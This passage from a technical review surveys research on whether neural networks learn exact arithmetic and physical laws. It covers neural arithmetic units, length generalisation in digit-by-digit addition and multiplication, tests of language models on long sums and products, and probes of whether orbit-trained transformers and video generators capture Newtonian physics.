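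In all these cases the unit could represent the exact law, which was as simple as x₁ + x₂ or x₁·x₂. But whether gradient descent found it depended on the random starting weights, the range of the training data and the number of irrelevant inputs.

### A good fit to the wrong function

In *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare compared the NMU with ordinary MLPs. They trained each network to multiply two numbers between 1 and 2, then tested it on numbers between 2 and 6.

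| Network | Adjustable numbers | Mean squared error, 1 to 2 | Mean squared error, 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with 1 hidden ReLU unit | 5 | 0.23 | 190 |
| MLP with 100 hidden ReLU units | 401 | 0.00000034 | 37 |
| NMU | 2 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹¹ |

The larger MLP was typically off by about 0.0006 within the training range and by about 6 outside it, where the correct products average 16. All its runs met the accuracy standard inside the range, and none did outside. A test on held-out numbers from the training range would not have distinguished the MLP from a network that multiplies. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare trained it for two million steps, compared with 50,000 for the NMU, so too little training is unlikely to explain its errors outside the range.

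The NMU can also settle on a wrong solution. On the two-input benchmark, it passed in only 68 per cent of runs on numbers from −1.2 to −1.1 and 80 per cent on numbers from −2 to −1. *Improving the Robustness* illustrates the cause with the single example −2 × −1.8 = 3.6. Weights of 1 solve it, but so do weights of −1/6 and −0.5, because the unit's two factors are then 1.5 and 2.4, and 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6. The NMU does not allow negative weights, so if gradient descent moves the weights towards this false solution, they stop at 0, and the penalty holds them there. The unit then returns 1 for every input.

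The remedy is to train with noise that cancels completely if all weights are 0 or 1. A modified unit, the stochastic NMU (sNMU), multiplies each input by a random number n, for instance between 1 and 5, and then divides the output by the product of the terms nW + 1 − W. If n = 2 for both inputs in the example, weights of 1 still give (−4 × −3.6)/(2 × 2) = 3.6, but weights of −1/6 and −0.5 now give 14.5, so the false solution no longer fits.

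With this change, the unit passed in every run on all nine ranges of the two-input benchmark. On the 100-number task with multiplication, which also needs a layer that adds, the gain was smaller:

| Training range | Runs solved with the NMU | Runs solved with the sNMU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 80% | 90% |
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 75% | 90% |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 0% | 0% |
| −1.2 to −1.1 | 0% | 0% |

It also removed every failure on the range from −2 to 2. *Improving the Robustness* attributes the remaining failures to using squared error as the training objective. Madsen and Johansen had likewise found that no unit learned multiplication on numbers from 1.1 to 1.2.

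### Perfect results with two trainable numbers

In 2025, Curry reported that his Domain Mixed Unit passed the two-input benchmark in all 900 runs, which covered four operations, nine ranges and 25 random starts. The average number of training steps it needed ranged from 1,400 to 7,800, depending on the operation. He changed only one of the benchmark's training settings, raising the learning rate tenfold.

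This comparison with the other units is uneven because the Domain Mixed Unit's selector is fixed in advance. Training only has to set two gate values and choose between two operations, whereas a NALU must learn which of four operations to use.

Curry attributes the much poorer results with a trainable selector to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the error is not at a minimum. For subtraction, the error surface also had a slope that pushed the selector towards wrong values. Even with the selector fixed, training on multiplication of the smallest negative numbers stalled at a mixture of about 20 per cent sum and 80 per cent product, which is close to the right answer on that range. Making the gate switch more sharply solved this, and he expects still smaller ranges to need an even sharper gate. His results also cover only two inputs, whereas the NAU and the iNALU failed because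 of irrelevant inputs.

### Units inside larger networks

These units were designed as parts of larger networks, where their inputs come from other trained layers. Nobody controls the range of those inputs, so it can vary, and many of the inputs may be irrelevant. The units became unreliable under these same conditions when trained on their own.

Trask and colleagues added a NAC to an agent that had to reach a square on a grid at an exact time. They trained the agent on times from 5 to 12. Without the NAC, its performance fell for times above 13. With the NAC, its performance stayed good up to 19, but it never reached the square for times above 20. Trask and colleagues suspect that the agent still relied partly on its LSTM, which received the time directly as well as through the NAC.

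The layers before the unit can also learn to compensate for a wrong weight. Madsen and Johansen jointly trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and a unit to multiply them. The recognition layers could learn to output 81 for a picture of a 9, and an NMU weight of 0.1 would turn this back into 9, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. They added another penalty to prevent this. After training on pairs of digits, the network with the NMU could multiply much longer sequences.

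*Improving the Robustness* reports results for a similar task, in which a network had to multiply two handwritten digits. The network had seen all the digits in training, but the test pairs were new. It gave the right product for 59.3 per cent of the test pairs with the NMU and 96.6 per cent with the sNMU. The sNMU also outperformed a network with fixed, exact multiplication, so the sNMU's noise seems to have helped the recognition layers as well.

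In practical applications, it is often unclear whether the unit does any arithmetic. Mistry and colleagues list uses of the NAC and NALU in predicting vehicle paths, scheduling live video streams and counting cells in images, and several of these networks extrapolated better with the unit than without it. But in 2020, Dobbels and colleagues found that a NALU did not extrapolate when they used it to predict far-infrared radiation from shorter wavelengths. In many of the applications that Mistry and colleagues list, the unit receives the internal state of an LSTM, which need not represent any quantity as a single number, and they doubt that a NALU's arithmetic contributes much there.

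Curry proposes adding units like his to language models, where they could improve arithmetic without calls to an external calculator. He leaves testing this to future work.

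## Can networks learn arithmetic on numbers longer than any they have seen?

The arithmetic units of the last two sections receive each number as one real value, so for a network trained on numbers below 100, the input 5,000 lies far outside the training support. If the network instead receives 5,000 as a string of digits, the digits 5 and 0 both occur in numbers below 100, and only the length of the string is new.

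Long addition shows how much this could help. To add 4,785 and 9,638 on paper, a child works from the right, one column at a time:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5 and 8 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 and 3 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 6 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 and 9 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading 1 of the answer, 14,423. Each row depends only on two digits and a carry, and the carry can only be 0 or 1, because the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible rows, and sums of three-digit numbers contain all of them. A network that worked column by column would therefore stay inside its training support however long the numbers were. Length generalisation means being correct on sequences longer than any seen in training.

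An ordinary network receives the sum as a string of characters and has to learn which digits belong in the same column. In 4785+9638, matching digits are five characters apart. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers they are 101 characters apart, a distance that never occurs in training on short numbers. Longer numbers can also have longer carries. In 999+1 the carry passes through every column, and with a longer run of nines it can cross more columns than in any training example.

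### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network for such problems. The Neural GPU writes the input into a grid of cells, each holding 24 numbers, and applies the same small trainable rule to every cell and its neighbours n times for an input of n symbols. Computation therefore grows with the square of the input length, which is enough for long multiplication. This growth is built into the network's design.

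They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, moving on to longer numbers once the network had mastered shorter ones. They compared it with two other networks on addition, counting an answer as correct only if every bit was right:

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
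| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error, whereas the LSTM could not fit products of 20-bit numbers. These are the best results from 729 training runs with different settings and random starts. Usually only a few of the 729 networks generalised to 2,000 bits, though a significant fraction did well at 200. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) changed the design so that all the trained networks handled inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with less than 1 per cent error.

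However, tests on random numbers can miss a serious fault. A carry passes through a decimal column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs. The chance of a carry passing through seven columns in a row is therefore one in ten million, and this happens in only about four of every million random sums of two 100-digit numbers. A network whose carries fail after six columns will get practically every random test right.

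The networks in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) solved more than 99 per cent of random sums much longer than the training examples. But most decimal networks became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than six digits, and binary ones typically failed beyond about 20 bits. Adding training examples with long carries didn't solve the problem. Networks trained this way on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30.

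Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network 1,121 times from different random starts and measured the carry length at which half of each network's answers were wrong. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94 per cent of the networks. About 5 per cent reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. From a rough extrapolation, they estimate that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that carries across 1,000 digits.

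Networks trained to multiply had similar failures. One that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers when a long row of zeros preceded each digit. It could compute 2 × 2 but not the same product with 99 zeros in front of each 2. Networks from different random starts failed on different zero-padded pairs, so averaging several networks would remove these errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

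### The memory a task requires

Some architectures can't generalise to longer inputs on some tasks, however much they train. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to look for a pattern in these failures. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. The simplest need only a fixed number of internal states. Others need a stack, where the machine can retrieve only the item it stored last, and harder ones need a tape it can read and write anywhere.

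Addition's level in the hierarchy depends on how the input presents the numbers. If a machine receives matching digits together, column by column from the right, it only has to store whether there is a carry, which takes two states. If it receives one number after the other, it has to store the whole first number, and no fixed number of states can do that for every length. Delétang and colleagues used this second form and classed binary addition as a task that needs a tape.

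Delétang and colleagues found that plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks that need more than a fixed number of states. LSTMs could handle those that only require counting, and only networks with a built-in stack or tape generalised on the rest. Many of the failing models had fitted their training data perfectly, and more data and longer training did not help. For every setting, the researchers report the best of ten random starts, which makes the failures more convincing and the successes less so. The transformers had to produce the whole answer in one pass, so the results don't cover models that write out intermediate steps.

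### Position encodings

A transformer computes each output by attention, which compares a query with every symbol in the sequence and takes a weighted average, with the largest weights on the best matches. Attention by itself ignores order, so 12 and 21 would look alike. Designers therefore give each symbol a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks its place in the sequence. If the encoding counts from the left and the network was trained on sequences of at most 40 symbols, position 41 is outside the training support. The network must still extrapolate to new positions, even though writing numbers as digits keeps the symbols familiar.

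Networks can fail abruptly on longer inputs. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027), a transformer that reversed strings of up to 40 symbols without error performed at chance at length 50. He and Wu also prove a theorem about networks whose decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as the input grows, such as a position or a count. For every such network, there is another that behaves identically on all training lengths but differently on some longer input, so the training data cannot distinguish the two.

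Whether a network relies on the step number depends on its training. He and Wu gave a recurrent network the current step number as an extra input, then shifted that number on inputs of lengths seen in training. When the task was evaluating expressions modulo five, the shift changed 33 to 55 per cent of the answers, and the same networks got 29 to 67 per cent right at length 500. On three other tasks, including reversal, the shift changed at most 0.05 per cent of the answers, and those networks made no errors at length 500. Shifting the step number on short inputs can therefore reveal a dependence that would otherwise cause errors only on long ones.

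For addition, it helps to label each digit with its place within its own number. If both ones digits carry the label 1 and both tens digits the label 2, a network can find matching digits by their labels, whether they are 5 or 101 characters apart. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduced an encoding of this kind, Abacus embeddings. The networks trained on numbers of at most 10, 20, 30 or 40 digits and were tested on every combination of two lengths up to 100 digits each. They generalised to sums in which both numbers were longer than those in training. To add 60-digit numbers, a network must also have seen the label for the 60th digit in training. Designers can arrange this without long training numbers, for instance by starting the count at a random value.

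*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) summarises later work that extended the range further. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported getting more than 98 per cent of sums of 100-digit numbers right after training on up to 40 digits. Cho and colleagues gave related digits the same position number and reached over 95 per cent on numbers six to seven times longer than in training. They also trained on up to 160 digits and reached 500. Multiplication has been harder. Cho and colleagues, in a second study, trained on factors of up to 10 digits and got at least 78.55 per cent right for factors of up to 20 and 15 digits. In 2025, Hou and colleagues went from 50 to 100 digits with 97 per cent accuracy, but only in one factor, while the other had one or three digits.

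A position encoding can also set in advance the longest input a network can handle. He and Wu cite a 2026 result by Guo and colleagues, who encoded positions as rotations that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps. The combination repeats only after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps, and their transformers copied strings up to exactly that length.

### Learning each step of the algorithm

All these accuracies were measured on samples, and the Neural GPU shows that samples can miss failures. Testing up to some length can't settle the matter in general either. Papazov and colleagues consider machines that move over a grid of symbols, reading and writing as they go. They prove that no algorithm can take any two such machines and compute a length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs. Guaranteeing that a network is correct at every length therefore requires an argument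 about how that particular network works.

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) gives such an argument for numbers of a fixed length. The network learns single instructions, and a loop repeatedly applies it to its own rounded output. The algorithm for adding two binary numbers p and q alternates between two operations. The first replaces each bit of p by 1 if exactly one of the two numbers has a 1 in that place, and by 0 otherwise, and records a carry if both have a 1. The second moves each carry one place to the left, into q. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1), the first operation leaves 10 in p and records a carry from the ones place, which the second moves into the twos place of q. Both numbers now have a 1 in the twos place, so repeating the first operation leaves 0 there and records a new carry.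 This carry moves left and becomes the leading bit of the answer, 100.

Each bit position needs four instructions, so 40 training examples cover all 4¹⁰ (about a million) pairs of 10-bit numbers. The examples are orthogonal, so they interfere little with one another. In the NTK regime, the average prediction for an output bit is then a weighted sum over the training examples. Examples that match the current state have positive weights, and the rest have negative or zero weights. If the bit should be 1, one matching instruction raises the output, which stays positive as long as fewer than four non-matching instructions lower it. In addition, at most one does. If the bit should be 0, no matching instruction raises the output. Rounding positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0 therefore always gives the right bit.

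A single network's output varies around this average because its starting weights are random. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that the average output of enough independently trained networks is correct on every input with high probability, and that the number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the bit length. The proof also covers multiplication.

The designers supply most of the algorithm here by splitting it into instructions, encoding the examples so that they don't interfere, and providing the loop. Training only stores the instructions. Each bit position has its own inputs and its own four instructions, so a network for 10-bit numbers has no instructions for an 11th bit. The result is exact but involves no length generalisation, since longer numbers require a new network. The proof holds for infinitely wide networks. Back de Luca and colleagues trained actual networks,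 with 50,000 hidden units, only on rearranging bits. For addition and multiplication, they checked the theory by calculating the infinite-width average on random examples.

### Learning from the moves of an expert

Papazov and colleagues use the same weights for problems of every length. A small network, the controller, sits on one cell of an unlimited grid that contains the problem. At each step it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. Its internal state h is a short list of numbers, and it has three trainable matrices for each symbol. One multiplies h to give the next state, and the other two score the possible symbols to write and the possible moves. The controller has no activation functions. The version for binary addition has 891 trainable parameters.

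The training data record every symbol that a hand-written program reads or writes, and every move it makes, as it adds or multiplies by the schoolbook method. They omit the program's internal state, so the controller has to learn what to remember, such as whether there is a carry. The recorded moves already show it the method, and the designers supply the memory.

| Task | Recordings | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested |
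|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The best controllers passed at the longest length tested, both on ten random pairs and on numbers made of one repeated digit, a kind of input on which the Neural GPU had failed. To add two 5,000-digit numbers made of nines, the program takes 50,070,010 steps, moving back and forth between the numbers, and the controller had to match every step. Some training runs failed, and success depended on how the learning rate changed during training. Two standard recurrent networks also passed at the longest lengths tested on binary arithmetic, which suggests that the recordings and the external memory matter more than the choice of controller.

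The training data alone did not determine this behaviour. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that matches the 11-state program for binary addition on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, so even a complete set of short recordings could not rule it out. Some of the larger networks they trained had enough capacity to represent this controller, yet five of six settings at each of the two larger sizes still passed at 5,000 digits. Gradient descent apparently tended to find the rule that also works on longer inputs, though Papazov and colleagues leave open why.

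To get from tests to a proof, Papazov and colleagues turned the trained controllers into ordinary finite machines. In one method, they recorded the controllers' internal states on random inputs, grouped nearby states, and merged groups until each combination of group and symbol led to a single next group. They then proved by induction that the resulting machines add or multiply correctly for numbers of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them, partly with programs that go through the finite cases. The proofs cover the extracted machines. Extending them to the neural controllers requires a further assumption, for instance that longer runs never produce a state that breaks the grouping. The researchers' tests support this assumption but don't prove it.

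An earlier system, the neural programmer-interpreter of Reed and de Freitas, had already learned exact addition with more supervision. Its training recordings also marked where each subroutine began and ended. In 2017, Cai and colleagues trained a network on recursive recordings of this kind and proved that it adds numbers of any length correctly.

### Learning the moves from answers alone

He and Wu remove the expert and train on inputs and answers only. They present their design as a theory of how the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, lets people generalise, but it also works as a neural network. It has a built-in memory based on "clocks", counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps. The trained controller can move a clock forwards or backwards or reset it to zero, but it cannot read the clock's value. It can only retrieve what it recorded the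 last time the clock showed its current value, or a value one or two steps away.

To reverse a string, the controller moves a clock forward by one for each symbol it reads, then back by one for each symbol it writes, writing what it finds at each step back. Only eight situations can arise, and all of them occur with strings of at most two symbols. The string's length is reflected only in the clock, which the controller cannot read, so longer strings create no new situations for it.

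He and Wu's clocks repeat after 2,310 steps. They trained controllers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them at every length from 41 to 500. On binary addition, with the lowest bit first, the controllers got at least 99 per cent of symbols right on average. The best published LSTM and transformer runs on this and four other tasks scored between 64.5 and 95.1 per cent. When He and Wu swapped in longer clocks after training, a controller trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

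The results for addition were less consistent when they shortened the training strings. Training on up to ten symbols produced a rule that gave correct answers for the sums in training but made errors on longer ones, more often in the higher bits. Ten symbols should have been enough, since inputs of up to nine symbols cover every situation that can arise in the addition procedure. With training on up to 20 symbols, the controllers added 99.2 to 100 per cent of pairs of 100-bit numbers exactly. He and Wu explain that a controller with spare internal states can use them to tell short inputs from long ones.

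If a controller with a limited number of states is correct on all inputs up to a certain length, it is provably correct on every input its memory can hold. This guarantee doesn't cover the trained controllers, because their internal state is continuous and noise during training only pushes it towards a few discrete values. Their success on addition has therefore only been shown on samples. No trained controller fitted multiplication even at the training lengths, because no machine of this kind can produce each bit of a product as the bits of the factors arrive. A hand-written multiplier given extra steps to calculate was exact for inputs of up to 100 symbols.

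### Checking every case

If a network receives only a few cells at a time and nothing else carries over between steps, it has finitely many possible inputs, so all of them can be tested. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses this to give a guarantee for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that reads a picture of three cells and returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program, the runtime, lays out the problem on a grid, shows the model three cells at a time and writes down its outputs.

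For addition, the three cells hold the carry and the two digits of a column. The carry is blank or 1, and each digit is blank or 0 to 9, which gives 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. Multiplication, subtraction, division and the other operations bring the total to 2,446. Mohsenvand trained additional weights, about 1 per cent of the model's size, on all of them. The original model had passed only 12 of the 2,446, so the arithmetic comes from this training.

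He proved, with the proof checker Lean, that the model is correct at every step of every calculation if and only if it is correct on every picture that the runtime can present. He tested all 2,446 pictures on a laptop, and the model got every one right. He also measured the margin between the score of the correct output and that of the closest wrong one. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 without a carry, so rounding differences in the computer can't change any answer as long as they shift no score by more than 1.51. Larger shifts could, and compressing an early version of the model to 4-bit numbers had moved some margins from 9.4 to −8.9, which made those answers wrong.

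The guarantee depends on the runtime, which is conventional code. Lean does not check that the runtime carries out long multiplication correctly or that it gives the network only the 2,446 known pictures, although the program checks at every step that the picture is a known one. The network does not extrapolate, because its training data contained every input it receives. The program around it handles the length of the numbers.

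Mohsenvand also proves that no finite test can give such a guarantee if each step can read all the earlier ones, as when a language model writes out its reasoning. For any finite set of tests, he constructs a model that passes them and fails on a longer calculation. The proof doesn't show that actual language models behave this way.

### Large language models

To find which layers of his trained model determine a digit, Mohsenvand read off the leading candidate for the output after each of its 24 layers. In the median case, the correct answer took the lead for good after layer 19 in addition and layer 20 in multiplication. He then replaced the part of the internal state typical of one answer with the part typical of another. Doing this after layer 20 switched the output to the other answer in 79 of 80 additions and all 80 multiplications, but doing it at layer 15 or earlier never did. These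 steps involve a single column, so the experiment doesn't show how a model adds two long numbers at once. Earlier studies that he cites traced addition circuits inside trained networks and found them correct on almost all inputs.

On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand tested ten other models on sums and products of long numbers, with 20 problems for each length. The prompt asked for the exact integer, and the models could write up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments or digits), including their reasoning. He mentions no tools in this test. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 for six of these models and for his own:

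| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 15 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
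| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The three strongest general models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, multiplied 20-digit numbers without error. A perfect score on only 20 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent. Mohsenvand did not test longer products. When the weaker models failed on long problems, it was mostly because their answers ran out of space, so these failures provide little evidence about whether the arithmetic was right up to that point.

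Getting 17 of 20 sums right at 1,000 digits would mean about one error in 6,000 columns if a model adds column by column and each column is equally likely to go wrong. However, the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sum in anywhere from 1 to 637 digits, and a single mistaken digit or carry would usually change only one or two. Hundreds of wrong digits look more like the result of skipping or repeating a column, which shifts everything after it. If so, the main difficulty at this length is keeping track of position, as it was for the small transformers, rather than adding single digits.

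These results do not strictly measure length generalisation, because the test does not establish how long the numbers in the models' training data were. A 1,000-digit sum may or may not be longer than any they saw.

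## Do networks trained on physical data learn the physical law?

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict planetary positions. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from his law of gravitation, which also gives the force on a planet and the path of a rocket to the Moon. Accurate predictions of orbits therefore can't show whether a forecaster relies on Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law or some other method that happens to work for orbits. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan says that researchers know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well, but not yet whether it has understood.

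Researchers can help determine whether a network has learned the physical law by testing it on inputs outside the region covered by its training data, or by keeping the inputs familiar and having it predict a different quantity, such as the force.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked for a different quantity. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions either weekly or every six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, into 7,000 bins. This let a transformer with 109 million parameters predict the next bin the way a language model predicts the next word.

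The transformer predicted planets' positions very well on new solar systems from the same simulator. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that assumes no planet moves. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state of a system, and the state determines all later motion. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a Newtonian inductive bias should rely on the state when it learns something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

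1. They made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each data set, the right answer was a different linear function of the state.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each data set, meaning that they trained it a little further.
3. For pairs of new inputs x and x′, they measured how close the copies' predictions were. With m_D for the copy fine-tuned on data set D, the measure is I(x, x′) = −(average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²).
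4. They calculated the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the transformer relied on the state, the value of *I* would be close to zero for the same pairs as it is for the oracle. The measured values did not agree in this way. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

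Vafa and colleagues then asked for the force itself, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other 99 per cent were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers, to its predictions. The search could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, so Newton's formula was well within its reach. They repeated it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions:

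| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to predictions from an oracle that averaged the two training examples with the most similar true states.

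Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The table supports a slightly weaker claim. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and all five samples come from one fine-tuned network, so the differences among the formulas may only mean that the network's predictions follow no short formula.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. A planet much lighter than its star follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The orbit alone therefore doesn't determine the force, whereas the oracle is given the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two true forces from each test orbit to the fine-tuning data, since the masses stay constant along an orbit and only the distance changes. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies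 with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the orbits because both bodies move noticeably. Symbolic regression then gave m₁/e^r, which at least decreases with distance, but from r = 10 to r = 20 it falls by a factor of about 22,000, while Newton's force falls by a factor of 4.

One possible reason for these failures is that predicting the next symbol does not require the whole state. Vafa and colleagues found some evidence for this in the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one.

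### Replies from 2026

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the physics it was meant to detect. They leave the network's weights unchanged and fit a linear formula, ŝ = W·h + b, which predicts a physical quantity s from the network's activations h. They then test this readout on simulations with parameters, such as the star's mass, outside the pre-training range. The readouts recovered the inverse-square dependence on distance, and their correlation with the true values exceeded 0.90 in the successful cases. Evaluations that retrain the network can reduce that correlation to about 0.05.

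Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. The fine-tuned model discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on the constant masses. This would explain why three of the five formulas contain a mass but no distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. On simulated supernova explosions, the networks had failed to predict the next state, and the linear readout of the gas's internal energy also failed. But fine-tuning the whole network gave an average error of 18 per cent, presumably because the network learned the new task from the fine-tuning examples.

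Still, a successful readout is weaker evidence for a law than it seems. To predict a planet's next position, a network has to compute how far the planet will move, which depends on the acceleration. So if a network predicts well, its activations must contain something close to the acceleration. Internò and colleagues derive a bound showing that the readout's error is small if the network's prediction error is small and the quantity is not too strongly curved as a function of the state. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that many quantities can be readable from a network's activations, and a readout does not show which of them the network uses. The two studies are compatible if the transformer contains information about the force but does not use it when learning a new task from a few examples.

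In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues started each of the 7,000 bins with its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network had to learn from the data which bins lie next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the released transformer and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a bin's coordinate had an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as a scattered cloud. Without an accurate value of r, the network can hardly compute 1/r².

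On a simpler problem, sine waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training symbols D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

If the number of bins doubles, the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well than bins, and Liu and colleagues confirm that with ordinary numbers, small errors build up as the network continues from its own predictions. But when Liu and colleagues added noise to the training sequences, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

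The resulting network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. To get forces, Liu and colleagues also had to shorten its context, the stretch of past positions it receives. Newton's law gives the next position, to a good approximation, from just the last two:

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) − GM · x(t)/|x(t)|³ · Δt²,

where M is the mass of the star. With a long context, a network can fit an ellipse through many past positions and continue it. With a short one, it has to calculate something like the last term, and Liu and colleagues report that networks trained in this way did represent forces.

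Their simulated data made this easier, because GM was 1 in every system. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the mass of the star varied by a factor of ten, so two positions would not have been enough to work out the next one. Choosing a short context also builds in some physics, because it assumes that the future depends only on the present position and velocity. The distances in the orbits with GM = 1 ran from 0.1 to 3.6, so the network only needed to approximate 1/r² well on that range. Beyond it, the approximation may fail as the fits to x² did.

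### Videos of moving balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested video generators on inputs outside the training support. They trained the models from scratch on simulated clips, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls in a perfectly elastic collision, or a ball thrown horizontally and falling in a parabola. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the remaining 29. Kang and colleagues then compared the speeds in the generated frames with those in the simulator.

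For a ball at constant speed, the law is again the identity function, because the output speed should equal the input speed. With 3 million training clips, a model with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012 on new speeds and sizes within the training range. Measuring speed in the true video gave an error of 0.010, so almost all of the model's error came from the measurement. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. For collisions and parabolas, errors were about ten times larger outside the range than inside it.

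Larger models and more data reduced the error inside the training range but not outside it. A medium-sized model trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 respectively outside the range, with no clear trend. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

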